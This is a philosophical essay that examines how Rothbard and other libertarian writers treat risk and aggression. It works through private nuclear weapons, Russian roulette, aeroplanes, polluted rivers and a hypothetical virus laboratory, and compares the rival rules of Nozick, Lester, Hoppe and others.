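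In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) started from the rule that people defending themselves may not harm bystanders, so someone chasing a thief may not fire a machine gun into a crowd. A rifle can be aimed to hit only criminals, but a nuclear weapon cannot, except in the very rare case where everyone in a vast area is a criminal. Rothbard concluded that using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them, is a crime against humanity. He rejected the old saying that only the will to use arms matters, and wrote of nuclear weapons that "their very existence must be condemned". He called nuclear disarmament the highest political good that people could pursue.

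Rothbard was writing about states, however, and did not say whether neighbours may disarm a private owner by force. A state that relies on deterrence openly threatens to use its weapons, whereas a collector may threaten nobody. In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard also warned that the balance of terror could fail "by accident or by the actions of madmen in power". An accident is not an overt act, so he was treating the chance of a disaster as a reason to remove the weapons, though through an agreement between governments.

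Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, turned Rothbard's point about aiming into a rule about ownership. The rule lets people own any weapon whose harm they can confine to its targets, from a pistol to a jet fighter, but not one whose harm must spill over onto innocent people. Which weapons are allowed depends on how crowded a place is. If a thousand people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement, but in a world as crowded as a packed phone booth, even a knife might be unlawful.

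This rule applies even to an art lover who wants an armed hydrogen bomb only to look at. Block and Block would let the art lover keep the casing. Yet they allowed nuclear power stations, aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses because these are not weapons, although an accident involving any of them could harm people far beyond the owner's land.

They held that if the owner and the neighbours disagree about whether something is a weapon, the neighbours' view should prevail. They compared the bomb to a man who rushes at a stranger with a raised knife, yelling "Kill!", and turns out to be an actor practising with a rubber prop. In their view, a stranger who shoots the actor has acted in self-defence.

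Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, objected that possession is a relation between a person, a thing and everyone else, not an act, and that in libertarian theory only acts can violate rights. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but people can do it in secret, and it is not an imminent attack. They compared the case to that of a woman whose husband has beaten her and will very likely do so again. In their view, she is not acting in self-defence if she kills him in his sleep.

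They also denied that neighbours' feelings can settle the question. In their example, Karen feels threatened by her neighbour's semi-automatic rifle, which is certainly a weapon. If her feelings settled the question, she could forbid the rifle. They argued that the actor forfeits no rights by rehearsing with a rubber knife, and that strict liability, which Block accepts, does not excuse reasonable mistakes.

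They may have judged the actor's case too quickly. Raymond had done nothing threatening to Courvoisier, whereas the actor charged at a stranger with what looked like a knife, which could count as assault under Rothbard's definition. But this does not help Block and Block, because a collector who quietly keeps a bomb has not charged at anyone.

Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, maintained that owning a nuclear weapon violates rights in itself. Fegley and Dominiak (2025) quote his arguments in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*. Block pointed out that thieves do wrong by possessing stolen goods, and that kidnappers are still committing a crime while they merely hold the victim in the basement. He added that people have no right to swing their arms if there is "even a danger" of hitting someone's nose. He considered an atom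 bomb in a city basement a "clear and present danger", and so an imminent one. He argued that Karen's case is different because a rifle owner can aim only at criminals, whereas a nuclear explosion would also kill innocent people for miles around.

Fegley and Dominiak replied that kidnapping is one act with lasting effects, because otherwise a kidnapper who died after locking the door would still be acting. They also said Block had assumed, without showing, that the bomb is a threat. They imagined a bomb owner who settles an empty part of space before anyone else arrives, and compared this owner to Rothbard's airport and its easement for noise.

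Their account of kidnapping is strained, since a living kidnapper can unlock the door at any time. But Block's examples do not support him either, because the thief and the kidnapper are withholding something that belongs to someone else, whereas the person with the bomb may own it. The comparison with the airport is also doubtful, because an unexploded bomb has sent nothing over the land that could give the bomb's owner an easement.

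### The bomb and the power station

Suppose a bomb in a basement and a nearby reactor could each kill a million people by accident. The best reason for banning only the bomb is that the reactor has a rightful use. Its owner can run it for decades without invading anyone's person or property, but nobody can set off the bomb in a city without killing innocent people. A ban on setting off the bomb therefore doesn't stop its owner from doing anything he has a right to do. But a ban on owning the bomb takes away a rightful use if the owner only wants to display it.

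Block answers that the bomb might go off. But the reactor might also fail, and a machine's purpose makes no difference to the people killed in an accident. His remark about swinging arms would also rule out all flying, because any aircraft might crash. Block has to appeal to risk to condemn the bomb, and then to purpose to avoid condemning the power station on the same grounds.

Purpose could still be evidence about risk. People who build bombs are probably more likely to cause an explosion deliberately than people who build reactors. But then purpose matters only because it affects the probability of harm, and supporters of Prohibition argued the same way about alcohol. Purpose is also a poor guide when the same object has two uses. A sealed vial of a deadly virus could belong to a vaccine researcher or to someone making a biological weapon, and a leak would be equally deadly in either case.

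Block and Block avoided a ban on aircraft by saying that no reasonable person would call an aircraft a weapon. The neighbours' view therefore prevails only if it is reasonable, a standard that Rothbard had rejected for self-defence. They applied the same standard to a bomb whose trigger is a mile from the rest of the device. A determined person could soon bring the parts together, but a ban on owning them might extend to stocks of copper and zinc. Block and Block admitted that no exact point separates keeping the parts from keeping a bomb, and they left this old problem of where preparation ends to context and the "reasonable man".

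### Tucker's exception

Rothbard argued that a court should do nothing when it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression. In a footnote, he supported this with a passage from *Instead of a Book* (1893) by Benjamin Tucker, whom he called the leading individualist anarchist of the late nineteenth century. Tucker opposed using force when it is difficult to tell whether someone is an invader, except where the need for an immediate solution is "so imperative that we must use it to save ourselves".

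Tucker's exception might well cover the dam, and perhaps the bomb in the basement. Rothbard neither adopted it nor explained why he left it out. Adopting it would have been difficult for him, because somebody would have to judge how likely and how serious a danger must be before the need counts as imperative, and he held that risk is subjective and cannot be measured.

Rothbard can cite Tucker for a strong presumption against force, but not for an absolute ban in uncertain cases, because Tucker did not accept one. Rothbard could fairly reply that he cited Tucker only for the general rule and was discussing courts, which usually have time to hear evidence. But a judge also faces an emergency if villagers ask for an injunction a week before the dam will burst, and Rothbard's rule for private defenders had no emergency exception either.

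Rothbard made some allowance for emergencies. In his 1963 essay, he wrote that people who violate an innocent person's rights to save their relatives have committed a crime, but that a court may later "mitigate the guilt". Villagers who broke into the dam's control room and opened the sluices would then be trespassers, though their penalty might be light. Tucker permitted force in an emergency, whereas Rothbard would at most forgive it afterwards. By the test Rothbard used for Courvoisier, the dam's owner has attacked nobody and may shoot the villagers before they reach the sluices.

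## Rothbard's argument that risk alone wrongs no one

Rothbard knew that his rule leaves people like the villagers in danger. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, right after explaining the overt act, he asked whether the doctrine imposes "an undue risk upon everyone". He answered in only a few paragraphs, under the heading "The Proper Burden of Risk". His conclusion that people may do anything short of an overt act of aggression implies that risk alone wrongs nobody, though he did not say so explicitly.

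### The proper burden of risk

Rothbard's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Life is always risky and uncertain, and nothing can change that.
2. Taking the burden of a risk off one person simply puts it on someone else.
3. Risk is subjective and unique to each person, so nobody can measure it, compare one person's risk with another's, or add risks up.
4. The law therefore cannot reduce risk overall, and it needs some other principle for deciding who bears which risks.
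5. The rule that people may do anything except commit overt acts of aggression is such a principle.

Rothbard concluded that people must bear the risks that come with their own person and property, and may use force only once an overt act has begun. He gave the example of self-defence, where having to wait for an attack to begin puts people in more danger from attackers but makes them safer from anyone who would shoot them for frowning.

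Rothbard credited the idea to the libertarian writer Williamson Evers, who had called it "the proper assumption of risk". Rothbard changed the name because "assumption of risk" already had a meaning in tort law, where it is a defence against plaintiffs who chose to run a risk, such as spectators who sit close to a ball game. He meant the risks people ought to bear in a free society, whether or not they have chosen them.

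People who dislike their share of risk may still pass it on by agreement, and Rothbard gave insurance, hedging and bonding as examples. Homeowners can pay into a pool that compensates those whose houses burn down. A farmer who fears that wheat prices will fall can hedge by selling the harvest in advance to a speculator, who takes the loss if they do. For a fee, a bonding company can promise to pay a customer if a builder fails to finish the job.

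Rothbard objected to one group "deciding that another group should be forced into assuming their risks". He meant people who force others to guarantee their incomes, but his words also describe the owner of the leaking dam, who gets the water while the villagers bear the danger of a flood without having agreed to it. Rothbard would presumably have said that an income guarantee takes people's money by force, whereas the dam has not yet taken anything. That reply assumes that endangering people is not a use of force against them, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Insurance does not solve the problem either, because the villagers would be paying premiums for a danger somebody else created, and a policy cannot bring back anyone who drowns.

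### Can the law reduce risk?

The fact that life is risky is a good answer to anyone who demands complete safety. But it does not show that people must put up with any particular risk, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse murder.

The claim that risk only moves from one person to another is true of Rothbard's own example, where letting Smith shoot earlier puts Jones in more danger. But some rules make everyone safer. When all drivers keep to the same side of the road, each is less likely to crash, and nobody else takes on the danger they have escaped. Rothbard would have left traffic rules to private road owners, but that view concerns who should make the rule, not whether it can reduce risk.

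A spark guard on a steam locomotive would likewise protect the farmer's barn without burning anyone else's. It would cost the railroad money, which Rothbard could count as a burden, but then his claim is only that every rule burdens someone, which is also true of the rule against murder.

This claim is also in tension with the one about subjectivity. If nobody can add risks up, nobody can know that the total stays the same when the law intervenes. Rothbard can avoid the contradiction if he meant that "overall risk" has no meaning, so that reducing it can never justify a law. He did say that social risk is as meaningless as the economists' "social costs".

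On this reading, however, Rothbard can no longer say that protecting one person must endanger another by as much. A rule can also be an improvement without anyone adding up everyone's risks. If keeping to one side of the road makes every driver safer, nobody needs to compare one driver's risk with another's. Rothbard made this kind of judgement himself when he said that his doctrine makes life less risky for people who do not aggress.

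### Can anyone measure risk?

The claim that risk is subjective is partly right. Two neighbours under the same flight path may face the same chance of a crash, yet one sleeps soundly while the other lies awake in terror. No one can measure how much worse the risk is for the second neighbour. The economist Ludwig von Mises, whose work Rothbard built on, gave another reason to doubt that risk is objective. He held that numerical probabilities apply to large classes of similar events, such as house fires, but not to single events such as an election.

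Yet the insurance that Rothbard recommended depends on measuring risk. Insurers count how many houses of each kind burn down in a year and charge the owner of a thatched cottage more than the owner of a brick house, regardless of how much either fears a fire. A court dealing with the dam would likewise need to know how often dams with similar cracks burst, not how frightened the villagers were. Rothbard based his law on physical invasion so that it would not depend on people's feelings, and the chance of a physical invasion does not depend on them either.

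Rothbard's claim that risk cannot be measured is stronger for dangers without precedent. If nothing similar has ever happened, there are no past cases to count, and experts' estimates may differ a thousandfold. A court would then have good reason to distrust any single estimate. But the risk from a cracked dam can still be measured.

Rothbard also relied on probabilities in discussing standards of proof. He rejected the usual civil standard because evidence that weighs "a mere 51 percent" for guilt is scarcely better than chance. If a court convicted a thousand defendants on evidence of that strength, about 490 would be innocent. If it demanded 98 percent, about 20 would be. Rothbard wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt but thought it hopelessly unrealistic to demand proof beyond all doubt, so he accepted that courts would sometimes convict innocent people. Friedman uses the 98 percent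 case to ask how libertarian principles could tell a court how much proof is enough, given the remaining two percent chance of violating an innocent person's rights.

This is awkward for the view that risk alone wrongs no one. On that view, a court that convicts on weak evidence wrongs only the defendants who are innocent, and it could compensate them if the truth came out. Rothbard did not want the court to risk convicting an innocent person. He gave defendants a protection against the risk of aggression that he denied the villagers.

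A court that convicts certainly uses force, and only its justification is in doubt, whereas a dam may never flood anyone. This difference may be a good reason to protect defendants more strongly. But Rothbard wanted judges to estimate each defendant's probability of guilt and apply the same standard to everyone, which would be impossible if nobody could compare probabilities between people.

### Why the ban on aggression?

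Even if the law had no total risk to minimise, Rothbard's rule might not be the right way to allocate risks. Its advantages are that it treats everyone alike, tells people in advance what they may do, and does not require officials to rank activities by how dangerous they are.

But a rule requiring anyone who creates a danger to get the consent of everyone they endanger would have the same advantages, and it needs no social total either. It would even fit Rothbard's remark that people should bear the risks involved in their own property, since the dam is the owner's property. However, this rule seems to forbid nearly everything.

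### The revolver and the aeroplane

Friedman illustrates the problem by imagining that he puts a single cartridge in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger. Nearly everyone would agree that the victim may knock the gun out of his hand before he fires. Friedman argues that if shooting people is coercive, so is doing something that has some probability of shooting them. He then supposes that the revolver has a thousand chambers, or a million. An absolute right against coercion should still apply, however small the chance.

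In the other case, Friedman takes off in a private plane that can fly a thousand miles. There is a small chance that his instruments will fail or he will fall asleep, and the plane will crash through somebody's roof. If exposing people to any chance of injury without their consent violates their rights, he needs permission from everyone living within a thousand miles of the airport.

Friedman asks what principle forbids the revolver and permits the plane. One possible answer is that people who fly allow others to impose the same small risks on them, but he thinks such implied consent would also justify taxation.

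Rothbard's overt-act test seems to separate the cases without any estimate of risk, because it counts aiming a gun at someone as an overt act but not taking off in a plane. But Barnett's version of the test does require an estimate, since an act must tend towards the crime "in some substantial degree". Pulling the trigger of a million-chamber revolver hardly does, and a flight with an exhausted pilot might well be more dangerous.

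In *David Friedman and Libertarianism*, Block (2011) at first blamed the problem on the word "absolute" and argued that people would interpret the non-aggression principle reasonably in practice. Lester replied that Friedman had used the word only for emphasis. The "non" in "non-aggression" is already absolute, so dropping the adjective changes nothing.

In his 2019 reply, Block distinguished a risk from a threat. "Everything is a risk, everything," he wrote, since even someone walking down the street might collapse and hit a passer-by. His test was whether flying threatens people on the ground, and given its safety record, he thought it does not. But if crashes per passenger mile quadrupled, and then quadrupled again, he said flying would approach or even pass the grey area where a mere risk turns into a forbidden threat. He again left it to the courts to draw the exact line.

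Lester objected that an extremely unlikely threat is still a threat, and that people can measure it only as a statistical risk. He argued that saying planes pose no threat redefines the word. He also complained that Block gives no principle for deciding when a risk is serious enough to forbid, or when the people exposed to it deserve compensation.

Lester is right that what Block calls a threat is just a large enough risk. A sixteenfold rise in the crash rate would not change what any careful pilot does, so if it made flying a threat, it would do so only by making a crash more probable. Block also treated risk as something people can measure per passenger mile and compare, though Rothbard had denied that they can. Block's answer deals with only half of Friedman's problem. If flying is lawful because crashes are rare, playing Russian roulette on strangers should also be lawful if the gun has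 enough chambers.

Lester would allow flying, as he would the flashlight, because a ban would impose far more on people than the risk does. A game of roulette imposes only on its victim, so he would forbid it without any weighing. His method gives the right verdict in both cases, but it requires the comparison between people that Rothbard rejected. Block objected that if he valued punching Lester in the nose at $100 and Lester would pay only $80 to avoid it, weighing would justify the punch. Lester answered that a punch imposes on a victim who hasn't agreed to it, and that the dollar gain is irrelevant. But then his method depends on first deciding which losses count as impositions, and the person who wants to play roulette also loses something under a ban.

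### Roulette and toast

The philosopher Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a version of Russian roulette in which the victim is asleep, the chamber is empty, and the victim never learns what happened. Smith thinks the player has violated the victim's rights even without causing injury or fear. He also thinks that other people could rightly have used force to stop the game, that the player deserves punishment, and that no amount of pleasure would excuse it.

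Smith then supposes that the player picks at random from a hundred thousand revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. With enough revolvers, the risk is smaller than that of starting a fatal fire by making toast. Playing still seems wrong and making toast still seems fine, so the size of the risk can't fully explain the difference.

Other philosophers have suggested that intention explains the moral difference between playing Russian roulette on someone and making toast, because roulette players mean to impose a risk and people who make toast do not. Smith responds with the case of a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays low-risk roulette on a sleeping person only because somebody has offered him a slice of toast for doing so. The man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but Smith thinks he behaves hardly any better than someone who does. Smith's conclusion also fits Rothbard's theory,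 since Barnett had dropped intent from the definition of an overt act.

Smith proposes separating how probable an outcome is from how far it would depart from the normal course of events. A revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes up is working normally, but if a toaster burns down the house next door, something has probably malfunctioned. Likewise, Friedman's plane crashes only if the instruments fail or the pilot makes a mistake.

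Rothbard's followers could use this idea to explain why playing Russian roulette with someone begins an attack and taking off in a plane does not, without naming a permitted level of risk. But they might not welcome its implication that villagers below a cracked dam would have a complaint before any water reached them, because a flood is the normal result.

### If every action is risky

In *Risking Aggression*, Borer (2010) defends Rothbard's position by arguing that every human action carries some risk of violating someone's property rights, so a principle that forbade all such risks would forbid all action. He argues that people must instead act like entrepreneurs, who make decisions without knowing the outcome. They may take the risk, but they are liable if a violation results.

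Borer describes a man who has agreed to become the owner of a house at noon and waits outside without a watch. He grows more confident that the house is his as the shadows lengthen, but he can never be certain. In another example, an amnesiac breaks into a car that he believes is someone else's but is in fact his own. He has violated nobody's rights, because a violation depends on who owned the car, not on what he believed or how likely he was to be wrong.

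Borer is right that nobody could live under a ban on all risk. But that doesn't mean the law must allow every risk, and Friedman asked how to tell which ones it may forbid. Borer's examples also concern mistakes that people can usually put right. If the man walks into the house at five to twelve, he can leave and pay for the intrusion, but a roulette player cannot compensate someone he has killed.

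In *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP*, Block (2010) praised the idea as original but called it "advanced libertarian theory". He preferred to "entirely assume away all such uncertainty" and apply the principle as if everyone knew the facts, though nine years later he turned to crash records. Assuming full knowledge is a sensible way to study whether someone may steal to save a life. But it cannot settle a question about risk, because once everyone knows whether the plane will hit a house, no risk remains to judge.

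### One chance in a million

Small risks look different when they fall on many people. Smith borrows an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he secretly dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of the million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose the harm is death.

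In the river case, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is one. That is an average over many such rivers, and the actual number of deaths would vary from river to river. If the individual risks are independent, the chance that everyone survives is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 36.8 percent, so the chance of at least one death is about 63.2 percent.

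Whether the risks are independent makes a large difference. Suppose that, instead of a chemical, a single device has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and killing everyone. Each person is in as much danger as before, and the expected number of deaths is still one, but almost certainly nobody will die.

| Case | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
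| Pond, one neighbour | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| River, a million people with independent risks | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| One device that kills all million or nobody | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| River with ten times the risk | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Rothbard's rules treat all these cases alike until somebody dies. If people cannot perceive the chemical, emitting it wrongs no one until a victim proves harm. An unexploded device wrongs no one either, because it has not crossed a property boundary.

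This makes wrongdoing depend on luck. Suppose two men dump the same amount of the chemical in similar rivers, and one kills a child while the other kills nobody. On Rothbard's view, the first is an aggressor and the second has done nothing that a court may act on.

Strict liability always depends on results. When Smith shoots at an attacker, he owes Brown compensation if the bullet hits Brown and nothing if it misses. Rothbard could still morally condemn a man whose risky act harmed no one, while denying that the law had anything to compensate. He began his article by listing acts, such as treachery and ingratitude, that most people think wrong but that do not justify force.

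The roulette case is harder to explain in this way, because it concerns force used before anyone knows the result. Suppose a bystander knocks the revolver away from the sleeper's head, and the chamber turns out to be empty. Under Rothbard's rule, either the bystander has assaulted an innocent player, or the player was already an aggressor even though the gun could not have fired.

Rothbard held that police who beat a suspect should go free only if the suspect turns out to be guilty, which points to the first answer. The bystander's right to act would then depend on whether a loaded chamber had come up, and nobody could know that in time. Rothbard's treatment of gunmen points to the second answer, because he called aiming a gun a threat without asking whether it would fire.

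The second answer is surely better. But the sleeper felt no fear and no bullet was fired, so only the danger that the gun would go off can have made the player an aggressor. In that case the risk alone wronged the sleeper, and the fact that the chamber turned out to be empty does not undo the wrong.

It does not follow that the man at the river has wronged a million people. If every tiny risk were a wrong, making toast would be one too. He might have wronged only the people who will die, since he has already done everything needed to kill them, even though nobody yet knows who they are. If the chance of at least one death is 63 percent, a court could reasonably doubt that anyone will die. But if each person's risk is ten times higher, he will almost certainly kill someone, and probably about ten people. Yet any resident who asked a court to stop him would still have a 99.999 percent chance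 of being unharmed, so under Rothbard's rules the court would have to turn every one of them away.

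## Rival libertarian rules for risk

Several writers share Rothbard's belief in self-ownership, private property and a general ban on aggression, but have proposed other rules for deciding when a risk is a wrong and who should pay if it leads to harm. Their rules would do more for the people by the river.

*Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), published in the same issue of the *Cato Journal* as Rothbard's article, discusses when people may stop someone from imposing a risk that nobody intends as a threat. Its examples include dams, nuclear reactors and biological laboratories that hold virulent organisms. To compare the rival rules, suppose that such a laboratory opens in a town of 10,000 people to work on a vaccine. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a virus will escape and kill ten residents, and nobody can predict which ten. Rothbard would let the laboratory operate. If the virus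 escaped, he would hold whoever let it out strictly liable, provided that the victims' families could prove the cause.

### A limit on probability

The simplest change to Rothbard's rule would be to treat a risk as a rights violation once it passes a certain level. Zwolinski explained the appeal of such a rule in a 2013 essay, *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*. Most people judge a risk by how likely and how serious the harm is, how much the activity matters and whether there is a safer way to do it, but the non-aggression principle gives these considerations no weight. Zwolinski thinks the principle is compatible with only two rules, either that every risk is permissible until it does harm or that no risk is permissible at all, and he finds neither sensible.

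The difficulty comes from treating rights as boundaries. A trespasser has either crossed a boundary or not, but a risk comes in degrees and may never cross one. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that Lockean rights, usually associated with laissez-faire, "present a different face" when applied to pollution and risk, because a right against every unwanted crossing would restrict a great deal of ordinary economic life. Extending the boundary to cover risks would restrict even more, while leaving risks out gives people no protection until the harm is done.

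A limit on probability would avoid that choice. The laboratory could stay open if the limit were 1 in 100 a year but would have to close if it were 1 in 5,000, and the idea of self-ownership gives no reason to prefer either number.

The philosopher Robert Nozick considered a more refined version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A court could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and call the act a violation if the result exceeded a fixed amount. A small chance of death would then count for more than the same chance of a bruise. Nozick saw that natural-rights theorists have no way to set that amount. They hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a neighbour's ten-dollar vase also costs the neighbour a penny on average. Since they set no minimum for certain losses, it is hard for them to justify one when the loss is only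 probable.

A defender could answer that the law often needs a somewhat arbitrary line, such as a speed limit, and that a rough line is better than none. This answer is good when everyone agrees on what the line measures, but the same laboratory looks very dangerous or very safe depending on how a court describes the risk.

| What the court measures | Chance |
|---|---|
| A fatal leak on a given day | About 1 in 365,000 |
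| A fatal leak in a given year | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fatal leak within thirty years | About 1 in 34 |
| The death of one particular resident in a given year | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A limit of 1 in 5,000 would close the laboratory if the court considered the chance of a leak over a year, but not if it considered only one day or one resident. The owner could also divide the work among ten buildings, each with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a leak. Every building would then pass, but the town would be no safer. So a court would need a second rule about which risks to count together, and the non-aggression principle doesn't provide that either.

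### Forbidding a risk and paying for the ban

Nozick needed an account of risk to defend the state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, describes a 1969 open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand in which the libertarian writer Roy Childs argued that a government that shuts down a competing protection service initiates force, while one that allows it gives up the monopoly that makes it a state. Nozick, who credited a long conversation with Rothbard for his interest in anarchism, tried to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined that one protection agency would come to dominate each area. It could then stop independent enforcers from putting its clients at risk by using unreliable methods to decide who is guilty.

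Nozick had to explain when people may forbid a risk. He began by asking why the law should not let people do what they like to others as long as they compensate them afterwards. Suppose that anyone may break a stranger's arm for full compensation. The victims are paid, but everyone else lives in fear of attack, and nobody compensates them for that. No single attacker has caused this general fear, which comes from knowing that the law allows such attacks. Nozick concluded that people may forbid acts that they would fear even if they were sure of compensation.

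The laboratory seems to be such a case, since residents would still worry even if they knew their heirs would be compensated. But fear is a poor guide to danger, because a town can be terrified of a harmless laboratory and unaware of a dangerous one that is kept secret.

Nozick also thought that a ban could be unfair to the people it restrains. His example was an epileptic who might drive for years without hurting anyone. Other people may forbid the epileptic to drive, but because driving is a normal part of life, they must compensate the epileptic for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. He did not want this principle of compensation to cover people who play Russian roulette on others or who use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. The laboratory looks more like that process than like ordinary driving, so the town could probably close it and pay the owner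 little or nothing.

Nozick raised an objection to his own principle. If the town has a right to close the laboratory, it seems to owe the owner nothing, and if it has no such right, it should leave the laboratory alone rather than pay to interfere with it. He answered that someone could have a right to forbid something on condition of paying compensation. Such a right is possible, but it changes the owner's property right, since other people can then override it for a price the owner has not accepted. Warren argues more generally that Nozick tacitly treats natural rights as restricted rather than absolute, and that his defence of the state fails at every step.

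Rothbard (1977) replied in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, published in the first issue of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*. He asked why the independents could not forbid the dominant agency's risky methods in return. He also quoted Childs on the danger of a monopoly that alone judges its own conduct. Rothbard thought state tyranny was a far greater risk than one or two unreliable protection agencies.

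His main objection was that once people may use force against risk, "the sky is then the limit". In the version that Mises Daily later published, he asked why a government should not lock up all black teenage boys, whom he described as the group most likely to commit crimes, and "compensate" them with healthful food, playgrounds and job training. He asked the same about a proposal to identify future criminals in grade school. He argued that the only reason such policies are intolerable is that nobody may coerce anyone not engaged in an overt act of aggression.

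Another reason, however, is that the boys have done nothing dangerous, and most of them never will. Locking them up punishes them for what others of their age and race have done. The laboratory's owner, by contrast, has personally brought a deadly virus into the town. A rule against dangers that a particular person has created would apply to the owner but not the boys. Rothbard's objection does succeed against the idea that compensation can limit what governments forbid. Compensation makes a ban more expensive, but a rich majority could still afford to restrain anyone it feared.

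Rothbard added that nobody can measure most risks. He made an exception for lotteries and roulette wheels, where the events are random, all of one kind and repeated a great many times. Friedman's revolver, with its spinning cylinder, falls under this exception. Rothbard also held that even a measured risk gives nobody a right to use force, so the difficulty of measurement plays no part in his case against stopping the game. It is a stronger reply to the laboratory example, because nobody has watched a thousand similar laboratories for a year.

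He was also inconsistent about total risk. In this reply he cited Childs for the claim that coercive interference with the market's handling of risk "increases risk to society". But five years later he wrote that social risk has no meaning, which implies that nothing can increase it.

In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) criticized Nozick on very different grounds. Rabinowitz accepted Nozick's ban on aggression and asked how it should deal with "non-aggressive risky acts", which have a legitimate purpose but may harm others. Driving and many forms of pollution are examples. Rabinowitz objected that Nozick treats each of these acts in isolation, as if it involved only one person endangering another. In ordinary life, people face risks from many sources at once and create risks of their own.

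If fifty laboratories like the first one opened in the town, there would be nearly a 5 percent chance each year of at least one fatal leak, assuming leaks are independent. A rule applied to each laboratory separately would treat the fiftieth the same as the first. Rabinowitz proposed choosing a goal and judging public rules by how close they come to achieving it. For example, the town might decide how much total risk each resident should have to face and license laboratories only up to that limit. Rabinowitz thought people should probably decide democratically who may make such rules, since it would be odd for any individual to impose them on everyone else.

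Rothbard would see this as much the same as Milton Friedman's plan for pollution, with officials deciding how much danger people must accept. Rabinowitz's proposal is most persuasive for risks that people impose on each other. Drivers endanger one another and benefit from driving, so a common rule can leave them all better off. Most of the town's residents, however, do not keep viruses, so they do not impose a similar risk in return. A vote might give them a say, but it might also let a majority that expects to profit from the laboratory impose the danger on a minority living next to it.

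### Comparing the burdens

Lester would compare the burden of a risk with the burden of forbidding it. In *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression*, a reply to Zwolinski, he argues that banning pollution is itself an aggression against people who need fires for warmth and cooking. An absolute rule against aggression would then forbid both the smoke and the ban on it, which he thinks refutes the rule. Where people cannot avoid imposing on each other, he would choose the smaller imposition and require compensation for any significant loss.

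Rothbard would deny that the ban is an aggression. He would say that the neighbours are defending a boundary that the smoke has crossed. Lester can answer because he first asks what burden each person's conduct imposes on the other against their will, and then uses the answer to decide what property rights people should have.

If the town closed the laboratory, the owner would lose the use of a building and perhaps years of work. Each resident faces a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. Lester says that the risk from a passing plane is probably too small to be worth suing over, and he might say the same here. The owner has much more to lose than any one resident. But Lester's verdict could depend on whether he adds the residents' risks together. If he does, they amount to an average of one death every hundred years, and the laboratory's work has to be important enough to outweigh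 that.

Lester believes people can make rough comparisons of this kind, and in his later reply to Block he suggests that judges could usually settle a clash by asking what a reasonable person would accept. That works for the flashlight, where one burden is enormous and the other tiny. The laboratory is harder because both burdens are serious, and reasonable people who agree about the facts could still disagree about which is greater. Lester concedes that judgements about liberty always have a subjective element.

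Block objected that weighing would justify forced labour. In his example, the only heart surgeon in town is about to leave for a holiday of poker and drinking when a much-loved inventor needs an operation. Because a life outweighs a holiday, Block thought Lester would have to let the police keep the surgeon at work. Lester disagreed. He argued that letting people use someone else's body without permission is an immense imposition, whereas being refused its use is a trivial one. This protects the surgeon, but the refusal is not trivial to the patient, who will die without the operation. Lester's answer depends on not counting the loss of help as something the surgeon imposes, which he can do because the surgeon did not cause the illness.

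Block also denies that there is any clash to resolve. He holds that two genuine rights can no more conflict than two true statements can contradict each other, so when rights seem to conflict, somebody has described one of them wrongly. If rights could clash, Block warns, libertarians would be "left at sea without a rudder", since the non-aggression principle and property rights are all they have. This explains why libertarians might wish that rights never clash. But Block's principle gives the town no way to decide whether the owner has a right to run the laboratory or the residents have a right not to live with the danger, because either description avoids a conflict.

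### Adding fault to causation

Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an economist and philosopher who had worked with Rothbard, kept the idea of aggression but changed what a plaintiff must prove. In *Property, Causality, and Liability* (2004), he argued that people should pay for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault, either because they intended it or because they were negligent. He took this view from the German philosopher Adolf Reinach. If a hunter accidentally hits a companion with a stray bullet, Hoppe thinks the shooter owes nothing and people must insure themselves against such accidents.

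Hoppe thought that Rothbard would probably have agreed with him, because Rothbard accepted that people must live with the ordinary risks of life. Rothbard's agreement is doubtful, however, because he held that Smith must compensate Brown after accidentally hitting him with a shot fired in self-defence. Unlike Brown, the hunters had chosen to take part in the same dangerous sport, but Hoppe's rule does not depend on that choice.

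If the virus escaped from a carefully run laboratory, Hoppe's rule would treat the leak as an accident, and the dead residents' families would get nothing from the owner. They would do better under Rothbard's own rule. But if the owner had refused to replace a worn seal, Hoppe could hold the owner liable for negligence. On Reinach's definition, negligent people do not want the result but could and should have avoided it. A judge could hardly decide whether the owner should have replaced the seal without asking how likely it was to fail and what a new one would have cost. Hoppe's rule would then bring back the law of negligence and the estimates of risk that Rothbard had wanted to keep out of court.

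Kinsella and Tinsley (2004) took a stricter view of intention in *Causation and Aggression*, defining aggression as the deliberate use of some means to invade another person's body or property. By this definition, a terrorist who sends a letter bomb is an aggressor, but the courier who unknowingly delivers it is not. The laboratory's owner is not an aggressor either, because the owner is trying to make a vaccine, not release a virus.

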